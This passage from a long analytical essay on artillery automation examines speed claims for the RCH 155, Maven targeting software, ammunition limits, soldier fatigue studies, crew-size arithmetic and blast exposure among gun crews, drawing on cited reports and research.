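| Time for 216 rounds | Over 180 s | 140 s |
| Rounds per gun | 9 | 18 |
| Rounds per soldier | 1.5 | 9 |

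The RCH 155 force takes at least 40 seconds less, or 22 percent, and fires six times as many rounds per soldier.

Most of the time saved comes before the first shot. Koziar gives maximum rates of six rounds a minute for the M109 and nine for the RCH 155. At six a minute, an M109 needs about 80 seconds from its first round to its ninth, which leaves about 100 of the 180 seconds for getting ready. The RCH 155 gets ready in under 20 seconds, then fires for longer, about 113 seconds, because each gun has twice as many rounds to fire.

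The first shell arrives sooner, but the bombardment is spread over a longer time, so the people at the target have longer to take cover before it ends. Koziar responds that one RCH 155 can send up to five shells along different paths so that they land within two seconds of one another. If each of 12 guns did this once, they could fire up to 60 of the 216 rounds this way.

Adding 20 seconds to 113 gives 133 seconds, close to the 140 that KNDS claims. The figure may be a calculation from the brochure rather than a timing of real guns, and Koziar mentions no trial. At the eight rounds a minute given in other reports, the total would be about 148 seconds.

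KNDS counts only soldiers "at the gun line". This leaves out the people who bring ammunition, repair the guns, direct the fire, guard the position and replace tired crews. If each force needed 60 of them (an invented number), the RCH 155 force would total 84 soldiers and the other force 204. The RCH 155 would need 59 percent fewer people instead of 83 percent, and its advantage in rounds per soldier would fall from six times to about two and a half. It would probably fall further, since the automatic gun needs more technicians. Each RCH 155 has also fired 18 of its 30 shells, so people KNDS didn't count must reload it before it can repeat the mission.

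### Waiting for a radio frequency

Combat experience from Ukraine suggests that the speed of the weapon can matter very little. Hoffman cites Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served on a Ukrainian attack-drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025, on strikes that took more than half an hour to arrange. Hoffman writes that the half hour went to "traffic" between friendly teams, not to approval.

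Jajcay's own accounts differ slightly from Hoffman's. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) puts the time from request to strike at about 15 minutes in the best conditions. Up to a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited up to half an hour for a free one. In an essay for CEPA, a Washington think tank, he writes that totals of over 30 minutes were not unusual. He doesn't time approval separately, so Hoffman's claim that none of the delay came from approval goes further than Jajcay's evidence.

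Queues explain delays like these even when no team is slow. If 12 teams share four frequencies and each flight occupies one for 15 minutes, the last four teams wait half an hour. A team that prepares its drone in half the time only joins the queue sooner. Similar queues form in artillery wherever many units depend on one airspace staff or radio network.

Hoffman contrasts the drone teams with mortar crews, which he argues are fast because the Army wrote their job down decades ago and drilled it. Jajcay agrees that a trained mortar crew can deliver fire in under five minutes, but he blames the drones' delays largely on cheap radios with few channels. Drill can't fix that shortage, which doesn't affect mortars because their shells don't need a radio frequency.

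Speed also matters little if the weapon misses. By Jajcay's count, 43 percent of his team's sorties hit their target, and enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. At 15 minutes per attempt, a team would need an average of 35 minutes to get a hit, even with no queue. These are one man's records from one team, and they cover attack drones rather than howitzers. But he counted results in combat, and few other sources on speed include such counts.

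### What the Army's exercises have timed

The boldest claim about clearance comes from the 4th Infantry Division's test of its new command network at Fort Carson in December 2025. Major Walt Ange, who ran the staff group that manages the division's airspace, told The Washington Times (2025) that clearance had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds". Checking that the airspace, the troops on the ground and the weapon were ready had previously taken up to 20 minutes. If that improvement holds in war, it would save far more time than any gun can.

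But the exercises were easier than a war. A month earlier, according to the U.S. Army transcript, the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, had said that the unit owned both the range and the airspace above it. Keeping aircraft and shells apart was "a really complicated problem" that he planned to take on in December. His soldiers had also spent a week training the recognition software on the same old wrecks they were about to shoot at, so it could be expected to find them quickly.

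The December test also had trouble at the calculation stage, where the new artillery software, AXS, couldn't yet compute every kind of mission. One soldier called the result an "admin shoot", slang for firing that meets a requirement without really testing the unit. The weather data for the guns still came from a system more than 15 years old. Overall, the division met 11 of its 13 main objectives.

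Moving data between organisations can be slow as well. In February 2026 the division fired a howitzer at a target supplied by the Marine Corps, using the Marines' data. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that such exchanges had historically proved "shockingly difficult". By then the division could fire six networked artillery systems instead of one, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026). In July the whole division took part in a ten-day experiment in the Californian desert. One of its officers says in DVIDS's *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* that the experiment allowed the Army to evaluate how quickly data moves, but the article includes no times.

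### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known figure on targeting software measures staff size rather than speed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Maven gathers satellite pictures, drone video and other data on one map, marks possible targets, and carries a chosen target through approval to a firing unit. Probasco reports that the corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the cell used in the 2003 Iraq war, which drew on more than 2,000 people and which many consider the most efficient in American history.

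Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. Their study was about how the Army got the software built. It gives no times and doesn't define the performance that the corps matched. The two headcounts may not cover the same jobs. For example, company engineers worked beside the soldiers during the exercises, and it isn't clear whether anybody counted them. The older cell worked in a war, while the corps fired at practice targets.

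Cogbill, a general in the same corps, did give the press one figure. He told C4ISRNET in August 2024 that soldiers could pass a target digitally in under a minute. That is useful, but passing the target is only one stage of a fire mission.

No later independent measurement seems to have replaced Probasco's figure. In 2026, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* still called it the most striking public measure, adding that performance had improved dramatically "by all accounts". Its other numbers are weaker because they come from an anonymous official, who credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain, and it doesn't explain how these gains were measured. CSIS also cites federal auditors who found in April 2025 that the Pentagon was not tracking concrete goals for the wider effort to connect its command systems.

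The Pentagon's independent test office might have filled the gap, but in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by more than half, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The office also dropped 99 programs from its oversight list. Whether or not Maven was on that list, the office now has fewer people to check claims like these.

### Targets struck in Iran

The Pentagon's main combat evidence for Maven comes from the war in Iran. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that officials claim more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours.

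Both numbers are rounded minimums, but they suggest that about half the strikes came on the first day and that the daily average then fell to about a third of the first day's total. This would make sense if planners had prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Striking targets from a prepared list is a different job from striking a truck that has just stopped beside a wood. The campaign was also fought mainly from the air, and its pace depended on how many aircraft and bombs were available. The totals don't show how much time Maven saved on each target, let alone how much it would save a howitzer battery.

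### Faster fire and the supply of shells

A battery that fires faster can run out of ammunition sooner. Suppose a battery receives 300 shells a day and uses 30 on each mission. It can carry out ten missions a day, however quickly it works. Cutting the time per mission from 390 seconds to 325 reduces the total from 65 minutes to about 54, but the battery would still need more shells to carry out an eleventh mission.

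Jajcay says in his CEPA essay that attack drones became common in Ukraine because of a "dire shortage" of artillery and mortar ammunition. Drone use in turn depended on how many drones factories could make. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukraine's drone use rose from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, while the number of companies making them grew from seven in 2022 to more than 500. Ukraine could not have increased its drone attacks this much just by preparing each one faster.

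Faster fire can save ammunition if commanders keep choosing targets as carefully as before. Under the invented rule, about four targets are still in place for the ten slower missions and nearly five for the ten faster ones, with the same 300 shells. An army short of shells therefore has a good reason to want speed. But Jajcay gives a reason to doubt that commanders will stay as careful. The vast majority of his team's drone sorties were against targets that another weapon had already hit, which he presumes was because commanders had the drones and might as well use them.

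Koziar claims a more direct saving, but his figures are inconsistent. He says the RCH 155 needs 216 rounds where an ordinary howitzer needs 516, and 353 where it needs 727. Those are savings of 300 and 374 rounds, but he calls the saving "roughly 235". He attributes the saving to the gun's ability to work closer to the enemy, which can't explain a difference between two guns firing from the same distance.

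### Less time for judgement

Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss, according to Probasco, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people share the work without breaks, each decision gets 72 seconds of one person's attention, or 36 seconds from each of two people if a second checks it independently. Many of the targets would be easy to dismiss. But a reviewer can't find out in 72 seconds whether a family is sheltering in a cellar, and people who review more cases in the same time tend to miss more of the errors.

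Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, argues that the software gives people more time to think. In remarks quoted by CSIS, he says analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. The percentages sound like a guess, but the argument is good. At those rates, an analyst with a 100-minute task would spend 97 minutes gathering data and 3 thinking about it. If software cut the gathering to 10 minutes, the analyst could think for 30 and still finish in 40.

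The same analyst could think for 3 minutes and finish in 13. The software allows either, so the result depends on what commanders reward. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps while it was developing Maven, judged the developers' progress by the efficiency of targeting. A target of 1,000 decisions an hour encourages people to take the 13 minutes. But the corps's soldiers still judged the fast system's performance, and they switched off recognition algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. They had company engineers close at hand, which a unit in combat may not have.

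### When both sides hurry

General Ellis wants commanders to make "more, better and faster decisions than the enemy", and the enemy wants the same. If both armies halve their clearance time, neither gains much on the other, but both have half as long to notice a mistake. Hoffman's description of Ukraine is the closest thing to evidence that this pressure to speed up is real, but it is one observer's account and doesn't measure how many checks either side has dropped.

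An army can answer that it will save time only on steps that need no judgement, such as calculation, loading and copying data between systems. Those savings are worth having, and they do not reduce safety if the machines are reliable. But they come to only 65 of the 390 seconds in the invented mission, and a commander who is losing guns will soon look for savings in the rest.

Another answer, suggested by Hoffman's comparison with mortar crews, is to drill the checks until people do them quickly instead of leaving them out. This should work for steps that are the same every time, like comparing a target with a list of forbidden areas, but it won't help much with finding a patrol that has stopped answering its radio. For missions near houses or friendly troops, a commander could decide in advance which checks nobody may skip, however urgent the request. Some targets would escape as a result.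 Under the invented rule, an extra minute of checking would lose about 13 percent of the targets still in place.

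## Does automation solve the problem of fatigue?

A machine that calculates or loads doesn't get tired, so armies hope it will work as fast on the third night of a battle as on the first morning. Whether the soldiers around it can keep up depends on what is tiring them.

Lifting shells tires the muscles. Lack of sleep slows thinking and makes people forget things. Long periods of monitoring dull attention, even in people who are well rested. These kinds of fatigue need different remedies. In *Effects of Continuous Operations (CONOPS) on Soldier and Unit Performance*, a review for the US Army, Belenky, Krueger and colleagues (1987) concluded that rest alone restores physical strength but only sleep restores the ability to think.

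| Automation | Tired muscles | Lack of sleep | Dulled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic loader | Removes most lifting, except refilling the magazine | Helps only if the crew uses the time saved to sleep | Gives the crew more to watch and less to do |
| Computer for firing data | Little effect | Removes sums that tired people get wrong, but somebody must stay awake | Leaves the operator mostly checking |
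| Drone in place of an observer on a hill | Saves a climb | Little effect | Adds hours of watching a screen |
| Self-driving launcher | Little effect | Lets the crew sleep on the road only if nobody has to watch the launcher | Adds more watching |

### Loading 640 shells a day

In 1989, US Army researchers had soldiers load a howitzer simulator at Fort Sill for 45 hours, at a rate of 640 shells a day. Each shell weighed 45 kilograms (Sharp, Knapik and Schopper, 1992, *Energy cost and post-exercise effects of a prolonged, high rate of fire*), so the crew handled almost 29 tonnes a day. The simulator pushed each shell back out instead of firing it, but the work was otherwise much the same as on a real gun.

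Soldiers took an average of 28.1 minutes to complete the fire missions in their first 75-minute turn as loader and 24.3 minutes in their sixth, presumably because they had practised. But their grip strength fell by 8.6 percent, and they reported more fatigue and sorer hands, arms and shoulders. Sharp and colleagues suspected that a longer exercise might have slowed the loading.

These crews had plenty of rest because five men shared three jobs. Each man rested for three hours out of every seven and a half, with a cot available. A well-staffed crew can evidently keep loading for almost two days, but the result is weak evidence of how long a crew that can't rotate would last.

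Two earlier eight-day field exercises had mixed results. In one, soldiers slept three to four hours a day and their grip weakened. In the other, they averaged 5.3 hours and their grip was stronger at the end, but about three quarters of the missions in that exercise were dry runs, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the crews had lifted every shell.

An automatic loader removes work that is hard, painful and likely to cause injuries. But in the simulator, something other than the lifting would have stopped the battery on the second night.

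### Four fire direction teams without sleep

Fire direction teams do little lifting, and lack of sleep affects them much more. *Artillery Teams in Simulated Sustained Combat* (Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, 1977) describes a study of four five-man teams from the 82nd Airborne Division. The teams worked in a tent inside a climate-controlled room in Massachusetts, using charts and slide rules instead of computers. Each team had a radio operator, two chart operators who plotted the targets, a sergeant who turned the plots into firing data, and an officer.

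Some researchers played other units and radioed in requests for fire, while others played the gun crews and answered the telephone. Their script repeated an equivalent mix of work every six hours, so they could compare a tired team with the same team when it was fresh. Each six-hour period included a break of about 48 minutes for meals and medical tests. The researchers told the men not to sleep or work in shifts.

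After three days of practice, Teams 1 and 4 began a session that they knew could last 86 hours. Teams 2 and 3 were to work two 38-hour sessions, with 34 hours of rest between them. Team 1 withdrew after 48 hours, at seven in the morning, and Team 4 after 45 hours, at four in the morning. By then, both had made errors that would have endangered friendly troops. Teams 2 and 3 finished both sessions, although one of Team 3's chart operators dropped out six hours into the second.

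Some missions were unplanned, so the team had to calculate firing data for a new target at once. The teams generally remained accurate on these missions, even in the last hours, but they became slower. In Teams 1, 2 and 4, the time needed to calculate a later correction rose by more than 35 percent, from about 30 seconds to more than 40. Video recordings showed the men working more slowly and checking one another more.

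For other targets, the team received the location in advance and was supposed to prepare the firing data when it had time, so that the guns could fire within seconds of a call. *Simulated, Sustained-Combat Operations in the Field Artillery Fire Direction Center (FDC)*, a shorter paper on the same experiment by Banderet, Stokes and colleagues, gives typical response times of 8 to 10 seconds at the start. After 42 hours, Team 1 took more than five times as long.

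When several missions arrived together, Team 1's typical response to a prepared target eventually took more than 300 seconds, although Army doctrine required less than 20. This was 10 to 12 times as long as at the start, so even the fresh team must have needed about 25 to 30 seconds at such times. The tired team often had not prepared the target, so it had to do the whole calculation while someone waited for fire.

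Haste also caused errors. The researchers counted firing data as accurate if they were within 3 mils of the correct answer. In Teams 1 and 4, errors of 7 to 14 mils on prepared targets became steadily more common, usually because the team had left out corrections, often deliberately, to save time. An error of that size in direction would move a shell about 70 to 140 metres sideways at 10 kilometres. But the researchers grouped errors by size without separating direction from elevation, so the published figures don't show where each shell would have landed.

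Team 1 also made more errors of 30 mils or more on its second day. Across the teams, men made such errors by swapping digits, misreading charts, ordering the wrong propellant charge or sending the guns the data for a different target.

### What a computer would have changed

Besides errors and delays, Banderet and colleagues counted the work on prepared targets that the teams never finished.

| Unfinished in the first 36 hours | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 |
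|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest session planned | 86 h | 38 h | 38 h | 86 h |
| Preparing new targets | 4% | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| Telling the guns which targets have priority | 8% | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Recalculating after the battery moves | 4% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Updating for new weather | 100% | 12% | 36% | 86% |
| All of these tasks together | 21% | 4% | 12% | 30% |

A computer would have prevented many of the errors, such as misreading a slide rule or plotting a target in the wrong place, which one chart operator in Team 4 did more and more often. Software can also apply a new weather message to all the stored targets at once. The updating, which the teams neglected most, would then probably have been done, provided that somebody had loaded the message.

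For priority targets, the sergeant only had to tell the guns the number of the most urgent target, but three of the four sergeants increasingly failed to do it. In most of these cases the guns already had the firing data, so there was nothing left to calculate. Banderet and colleagues suspect that the team missed the radio message or forgot it because they were busy catching up with other work.

Team 4's radio operator neglected a more dangerous task, decoding reports of where friendly units were. The share he left undone rose from about 30 percent to about 80 percent. Equipment that sends positions automatically would have done most of this work for him. But a patrol that reports by voice still depends on an operator who is awake enough to hear it and enter its position.

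According to the researchers, the teams did best at work that other people were waiting for. Only one man was responsible for updating information, and nobody asked him for the results or complained if he skipped it. This suggests that software could help with more than arithmetic, by warning the operator when a weather message or position report is getting old. He would then have to respond to a prompt instead of remembering the task himself, although an exhausted operator could still dismiss the warning.

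*The Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Performance During Continuous Combat Operations*, by Belenky, Penetar and colleagues, gives a later and more alarming account of the experiment. It reports that fresh teams questioned a request to fire on a hospital, while tired teams fired without hesitation because they had not kept their situation map up to date. Belenky worked at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, which took part in the study, so he may have known details that Banderet left out. But neither of Banderet's papers mentions the hospital, and the longer one records that Team 4's officer was still concerned about restricted areas until the team gave up.

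Four teams are too few to establish how quickly fire direction staff generally break down. Teams 1 and 4 had also been less skilled at the start, and Team 4 had the least experience. Both teams faced the 86-hour session, so nobody can separate the effect of poor preparation from that of expecting three and a half days without sleep. Both withdrew at or near the time of night when the body is least alert. Banderet and colleagues warned against treating 48 hours as a true limit, because teams in combat might have carried on, though perhaps with worse results.

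The room was also warm, dry and well lit, and nobody had to pack up the tent or dig a position. More importantly, every team worked by hand. The study identifies tasks that tired people neglect, but any claim about what a computer would have changed is an inference. The Army could test that inference by giving tired teams modern software and the same mixture of missions, then counting what they forget.

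### A gun battalion in West Germany

In 1978, a Walter Reed team spent six months following an American battalion with 8-inch guns, among the heaviest the Army had. The commander of the corps artillery wanted to know how long crews could keep up a high rate of fire. *Human Factors in Sustaining High Rates of Artillery Fire* (Manning, 1985) describes much the same pattern as Banderet. Tired gun crews still fired accurately and on time, but they put up camouflage nets slowly or not at all and left machine guns unmanned.

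This partly supports the case for automatic loading, because a crew that isn't lifting shells has more time and energy for camouflage nets and guard duty. But an army that uses the loader to cut the crew from five to two has fewer people to do those jobs.

Manning put the endurance of a typical battalion at about 36 hours, which he called "a reasonable guess", and thought potentially fatal lapses likely after 24. The 36-hour figure had come from laboratory research before the visits, and his team saw no reason to change it. He believed a battalion might last 60 or even 72 hours if its leaders slept and its soldiers could do one another's jobs.

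He found little of either. Officers agreed that sleep was important but treated their own need for it as a weakness. In one 36-hour evaluation, a soldier with a newly plastered leg dragged himself and his crutches into the fire direction vehicle because he was the best operator of the battalion's FADAC computer. The computer did the calculations, but the battalion depended on one man to operate it, so he had to stay awake.

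Another battery worked out a shift system during an eight-day exercise and used it again in its official evaluation. The evaluators marked the battery down for lack of enthusiasm because they found people asleep. If a machine saves time, commanders who expect such treatment are unlikely to use that time for sleep.

### The people who sleep least

An automatic loader mostly relieves gun crews, who may not be the soldiers most short of sleep. Belenky and colleagues found that during 14-day exercises in the Californian desert, soldiers in squads and vehicle crews slept seven to eight hours a night, while those in battalion and brigade headquarters slept little more than four. These were tank and infantry units, but artillery also relies on headquarters to check and approve its fire.

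Those checks are the kind of work that lack of sleep damages most. In a Walter Reed laboratory experiment, people did about 25 percent less useful mental work for each day they went without sleep. They usually slowed down to stay accurate, which isn't possible when a mission has to go out in seconds. In a British field trial that Belenky and colleagues describe in their 1987 review, observers judged a platoon with no sleep ineffective after three nights. A platoon that slept an hour and a half a night lasted six days, and one that slept three hours a night was still effective when the trial ended after nine days.

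In a night battle during the 1991 Gulf War, American crews in Bradley armoured vehicles met an Iraqi column after more than 48 hours with only short, broken sleep. They aimed well, but one or two of them no longer knew which way their own line faced, and they destroyed two American Bradleys. The crews of the destroyed vehicles survived. Belenky interviewed the soldiers afterwards and considered the mistake typical of sleep loss, though darkness and confusion would also explain it. Automatic aiming would not have helped, because the crews were already hitting what they aimed at.

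A machine that can fire all night may also tempt commanders to keep people awake to run it. Belenky and colleagues describe a computer model of an artillery unit whose soldiers slept between four and seven hours a night. For the first two or three days, the unit that slept four hours put more shells on target because it had more time to work. It then fell behind the unit that slept seven hours, and its output kept falling. The model used results from laboratory tests of mental work, not counts of shells fired by a real battery, so exactly when the longer-sleeping unit would pull ahead is uncertain. The model also describes crews that load by hand. With an automatic loader, tiredness would reduce the number of shells fired less directly, and commanders might take longer to notice that tired soldiers were making worse decisions.

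### Can two people keep a gun going?

Critics of very small crews object that a crew of two has nobody to relieve it. The RCH 155 has a crew of two. The cancelled American NLOS-C also needed two soldiers, compared with five for the older M109, according to StrategyPage's *The Future Gets Mugged By Reality* (2009).

The objection is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose a gun must be ready to fire day and night, and a certain number of its posts must always have someone awake in them. The most time the crew can have off duty is its total hours minus the hours needed to staff those posts.

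| Invented arrangement | People | Posts always filled | Hours off duty per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-loaded gun | 5 | 3 | 9.6 |
| Automatic gun, crew of three | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Automatic gun, crew of two | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Automatic gun, crew of two, one on watch | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Automatic gun, two crews of two | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The five men who took turns loading the simulator at Fort Sill had the 9.6 hours off shown in the top row. If both members of a single two-person crew must stay ready, neither has any time off, so the critics are right about that case. Adding a third soldier gives everyone eight hours off, which must cover sleep, meals and maintenance. That is a strong argument for keeping the third seat in the US Army's XM1776, whose crew might otherwise shrink to two.

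Two soldiers could instead take turns, one listening to the radio while the other sleeps. They would have to know each other's jobs, and the gun would not always be ready to fire at once. People think and react poorly for 15 to 30 minutes after waking, according to Belenky and colleagues, so a commander woken after an hour's sleep may have to judge a fire mission before he can think clearly. Short naps help, and in British research four separate hours of sleep restored people as well as four hours in a row. But sleep that noise interrupts every few minutes does much less good, and the radio makes the cab a noisy place to sleep.

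A crew of two also has to wake the sleeping soldier whenever the other's work needs checking. The 1987 review recommends that a second person check decisions and calculations after 24 to 36 hours without sleep. Manning wanted exhausted sentries to stand guard in pairs, even if one of them slept, because people that tired can hallucinate.

Losing one person is also more serious in a small crew, since a crew of two would lose half its people. When the five-man Team 3 lost its chart operator, the officer took over his chart and the remaining four worked for another 32 hours. The team left 10 percent of the work on prepared targets undone in 36 hours, compared with 12 percent in its first session with all five men.

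An army can answer the objection by giving each gun a second crew. Two crews of two are still one person fewer than the five who work an M109, and each soldier could have up to 12 hours off a day. But the second crew would use up most of the manpower saved by automation, and extra technicians would use up some of the rest. An army that bought automatic guns because it was short of recruits may not be willing to add a second crew. Belenky and colleagues doubted that the US Army could generally fight in shifts, although they recommended enough staff for shifts in command posts and communications.

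The second crew must also be able to sleep. Team 2 had 34 hours of rest between its two sessions and a dormitory to sleep in, but four of its five members slept badly the night before the second session. A relief crew near the front would have worse sleeping conditions and more to worry about, and it would have to reach the hidden gun without leading enemy drones to it.

Remote operation could make relief easier, because a fresh crew in another vehicle could take control without going near the weapon. One crew could then watch the launchers while another slept several kilometres away from them. The incoming crew would need a proper handover covering where each launcher is, whether it is loaded and which missions are waiting. A crew that has been awake for two days is likely to have stopped recording this information.

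## Does distance from the weapon protect artillery soldiers?

Armies want to move crews away from their guns mainly because the distance should keep soldiers alive, though it may also help them sleep. How much distance a crew needs depends on the hazard. Enemy shells and drones threaten crews in war, but their own ammunition and the blast of their own guns can injure them even in peacetime training.

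### Four hazards

An army that wants to protect its artillery crews can put them in three places. In the RCH 155, two soldiers sit in a cab a few metres from the unmanned turret. With the DeepFires launcher, the crew sits in a separate control vehicle. The third option is to put the operators far behind the front, with nobody near the weapon.

Counter-battery fire threatens everyone close to the gun. Shells aimed at a gun scatter around it, so a cab on the same vehicle is about as likely to be hit as the turret. The cab's armour can stop splinters but not a direct hit from a heavy shell. A control vehicle several hundred metres away is usually outside the danger area if the enemy is aiming at the gun.

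Distance from the weapon protects soldiers less against drones than against shells. Shells are aimed at a reported position, but the pilot of an attack drone sees the target through a camera and may choose to hit the cab rather than the turret. A separate control vehicle gives the pilot a second target and protects its crew only while the enemy doesn't notice it. For full protection, the crew has to stay out of the drones' range, which can be many kilometres.

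Ammunition can explode by accident as well as when the enemy hits it. In August 2017, propellant caught fire inside a South Korean K9 howitzer during a live-fire exercise, killing three soldiers. An unmanned turret keeps the crew out of the compartment where this happens, but the wall between the turret and the cab must still withstand the fire or explosion.

Blast from the crew's own gun is the easiest hazard to escape. In open air, a weak pressure wave loses about half its pressure each time the distance doubles, so someone 100 metres from the muzzle feels about a twentieth of the pressure at 5 metres.

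| Hazard | Crew in the cab, unmanned turret | Crew in a distant control vehicle | Nobody near the weapon or the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-battery fire | Reduced by armour | Mostly removed, unless the enemy finds the vehicle | Removed |
| Drones | Hardly changed | Reduced while the vehicle stays hidden | Removed if the operators are out of range |
| Ammunition explosion | Reduced | Removed, except while people reload | Removed, except while people reload |
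| Blast from the gun | Probably reduced | Removed | Removed |

The right-hand column describes an ideal, because somebody still has to bring ammunition and repair the gun.

### Guns and crews lost in Ukraine

Ukraine destroyed or disabled more than 900 Russian self-propelled howitzers in the first 39 months of the full-scale war, according to Trench Art's newsletter article *Dug In and Camouflaged, Russian Artillery Is 'Quite Hard to Destroy'*. That is nearly half the number that Russia's land forces had in active service before the war. But a crew can survive the loss of its gun, for example by sheltering away from it between missions. Estimating how many lives an uncrewed gun would save requires knowing how many soldiers die for each gun lost, which armies at war seldom publish.

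Drones and artillery both contributed to these losses. The Dignified Rant's *The King of Battle is Not Amused* (2026), a blog post, quotes an estimate that drones now account for 70 to 80 percent of battlefield losses. The estimate is second-hand, and because it covers losses of every kind, it doesn't show how many gun crews drones kill. Drones' share of losses can also rise without shells becoming less dangerous. If shells and drones each caused 50 losses a month, and drones later caused 200, the drones' share would rise from 50 to 80 percent even though shells still caused 50.

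*The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a paper by Sidharth Kaushal and Sam Cranny-Evans for RUSI, a London defence institute, provides better evidence on counter-battery fire. It finds that Russia now routinely uses precision strikes for counter-battery missions, and that drones complement its artillery but have not replaced it. A drone can find a gun for other weapons, correct the shells fired at it, or attack it directly, so a crew that escapes one of these threats may still face the others.

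Sources disagree on how artillery crews can best survive. Shephard Media's *Artillery lessons from the war in Ukraine spotlight future capability priorities* recommends mobility, while Trench Art, citing a Ukrainian drone operator, reports that hidden guns survive much better than mobile ones. Each may be right about a different hazard. Driving away avoids shells aimed at the old position, but drones can easily notice and follow a moving vehicle. RUSI also describes many Russian reconnaissance troops with long experience of finding small, mobile targets.

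The RCH 155's two soldiers may be safer in their cab than a larger crew in a turret, but they may also take longer to dig a shelter for the gun and cover it with nets. This would be a disadvantage if hiding matters more than moving.

### How strong the blast is

Blast overpressure is the sudden rise in air pressure around a weapon when it fires. *Defense Health Care* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes high-level blast, which comes from enemy munitions and can maim people immediately, from the low-level blast of a soldier's own weapon. A single low-level blast doesn't usually cause even a mild brain injury, but researchers disagree about whether hundreds or thousands of them together can cause one.

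Since 2022 the Pentagon has treated 4 pounds per square inch (psi) as the level at which blast may start to affect health. That is about 28 kilopascals (kPa), or a little over a quarter of normal air pressure. The Pentagon's list of weapons that can exceed this level includes howitzers, mortars, shoulder-fired rockets, heavy machine guns and the charges soldiers use to blow open walls and doors.

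Wiri, Massow and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic monitoring of service members to quantify blast exposure levels*, put gauges on the heads, chests and shoulders of 202 American service members during ordinary training. The 57 who trained with the M777 howitzer produced 2,703 recordings. The vast majority were below 4 psi, and the highest was about 6.4 psi. Recordings from shoulder-fired weapons reached 13.1 psi, because the soldier holds the tube beside his head.

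A blast can be measured by its peak pressure or by its impulse, which also accounts for how long the pressure lasts. The howitzer had the lowest median peak pressure of the five groups of weapons but the highest median impulse, nearly twice that of the shoulder-fired weapons. The gauges on howitzer crews did not record anything below 2 psi, so both howitzer medians are probably too high. Even so, if duration affects the risk to the brain, a limit based only on peak pressure will make howitzers look safer than they are.

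Blast exposure also depends on where a soldier stands around the gun. Wiri and colleagues measured peak pressures from 1.2 to 2.9 psi on head gauges worn by nine soldiers around one M777 as it fired. The gunner's gauge recorded two peaks, one from the muzzle and another from the wave reflecting off the ground. Larger propellant charges produced stronger blasts. The M777 is an open gun, so these readings don't show how much a closed cab would help.

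Observers may also worry about blast. An artillery officer quoted in Task & Purpose's *Army to study how sniper rifle, anti-armor and artillery fire impact brain* said that people watching from a mile away are exposed to hundreds of explosions while each gun section fires about 30 rounds. He gave no measurements, and a pressure wave is very weak after a mile, so crews beside the guns have much more reason for concern.

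### The gun crews that fired at Islamic State

In 2016 and 2017, a small number of American artillery batteries bombarded Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Philipps (2023), a New York Times reporter, interviewed more than 40 gun-crew veterans and their families. Many of the veterans had come home with insomnia, memory loss, panic attacks and depression, and a few with hallucinations. All four batteries he examined had lost at least one member to suicide.

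Most of these soldiers had seen no close fighting. What set their service apart was the number of shells they had fired.

| Campaign | Rounds fired | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | Average of 70 per crew | Six weeks |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Average of 260 per crew | First months |
| Alpha Battery, Syria, 2017 | More than 1,100 per gun | Two months |
| Fox Battery, Syria, 2017 | About 10,000 from some guns | A few months |

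Marine Corps researchers later studied Fox Battery's medical records, but didn't examine or interview any Marines. In a 2019 report, they found that more than half of the battery's Marines had eventually been diagnosed with traumatic brain injury, which they attributed to the Marines firing their own guns. They warned that such firing could incapacitate crews "faster than combat replacements can be trained to replace them".

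A rough comparison suggests that brain injuries were unusually common in Fox Battery. In American military jobs with a high risk of blast, about 2.4 percent of people receive a first diagnosis of brain injury each year. At that rate, a battery of 100 would have about five cases in two years, and Fox Battery had roughly ten times as many. Doctors may have looked harder once they knew about the problem, but that would explain the whole difference only if doctors elsewhere had missed a great many cases.

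The comparison can't show that blast was responsible. The crews worked up to 20 hours a day, slept in foxholes and lived under constant strain, which could cause many of the same symptoms. Philipps found his veterans by looking into units with known problems, and he had no similar group that had worked as hard without firing. A Defense Department laboratory has found a distinctive pattern of microscopic scars in the brains of dead veterans who had been exposed to blast, but when Philipps wrote, the laboratory had not examined a brain from any of these artillery units.

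Each crew fired so many rounds partly because there were so few crews. Commanders kept the number of troops in Syria to a minimum, which left no relief shifts. Automation could also concentrate blast exposure on fewer people. In the manufacturer's comparison of the two guns, 144 soldiers with M109s fire nine rounds per gun, while 24 soldiers with RCH 155s fire 18 rounds per gun. If each soldier is exposed to every shot from his own gun, total exposures fall from 1,296 to 432, but each remaining soldier is exposed twice as often. The RCH 155's cab would have to halve the effect of each blast to leave those soldiers no worse off.

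### What the medical studies can establish

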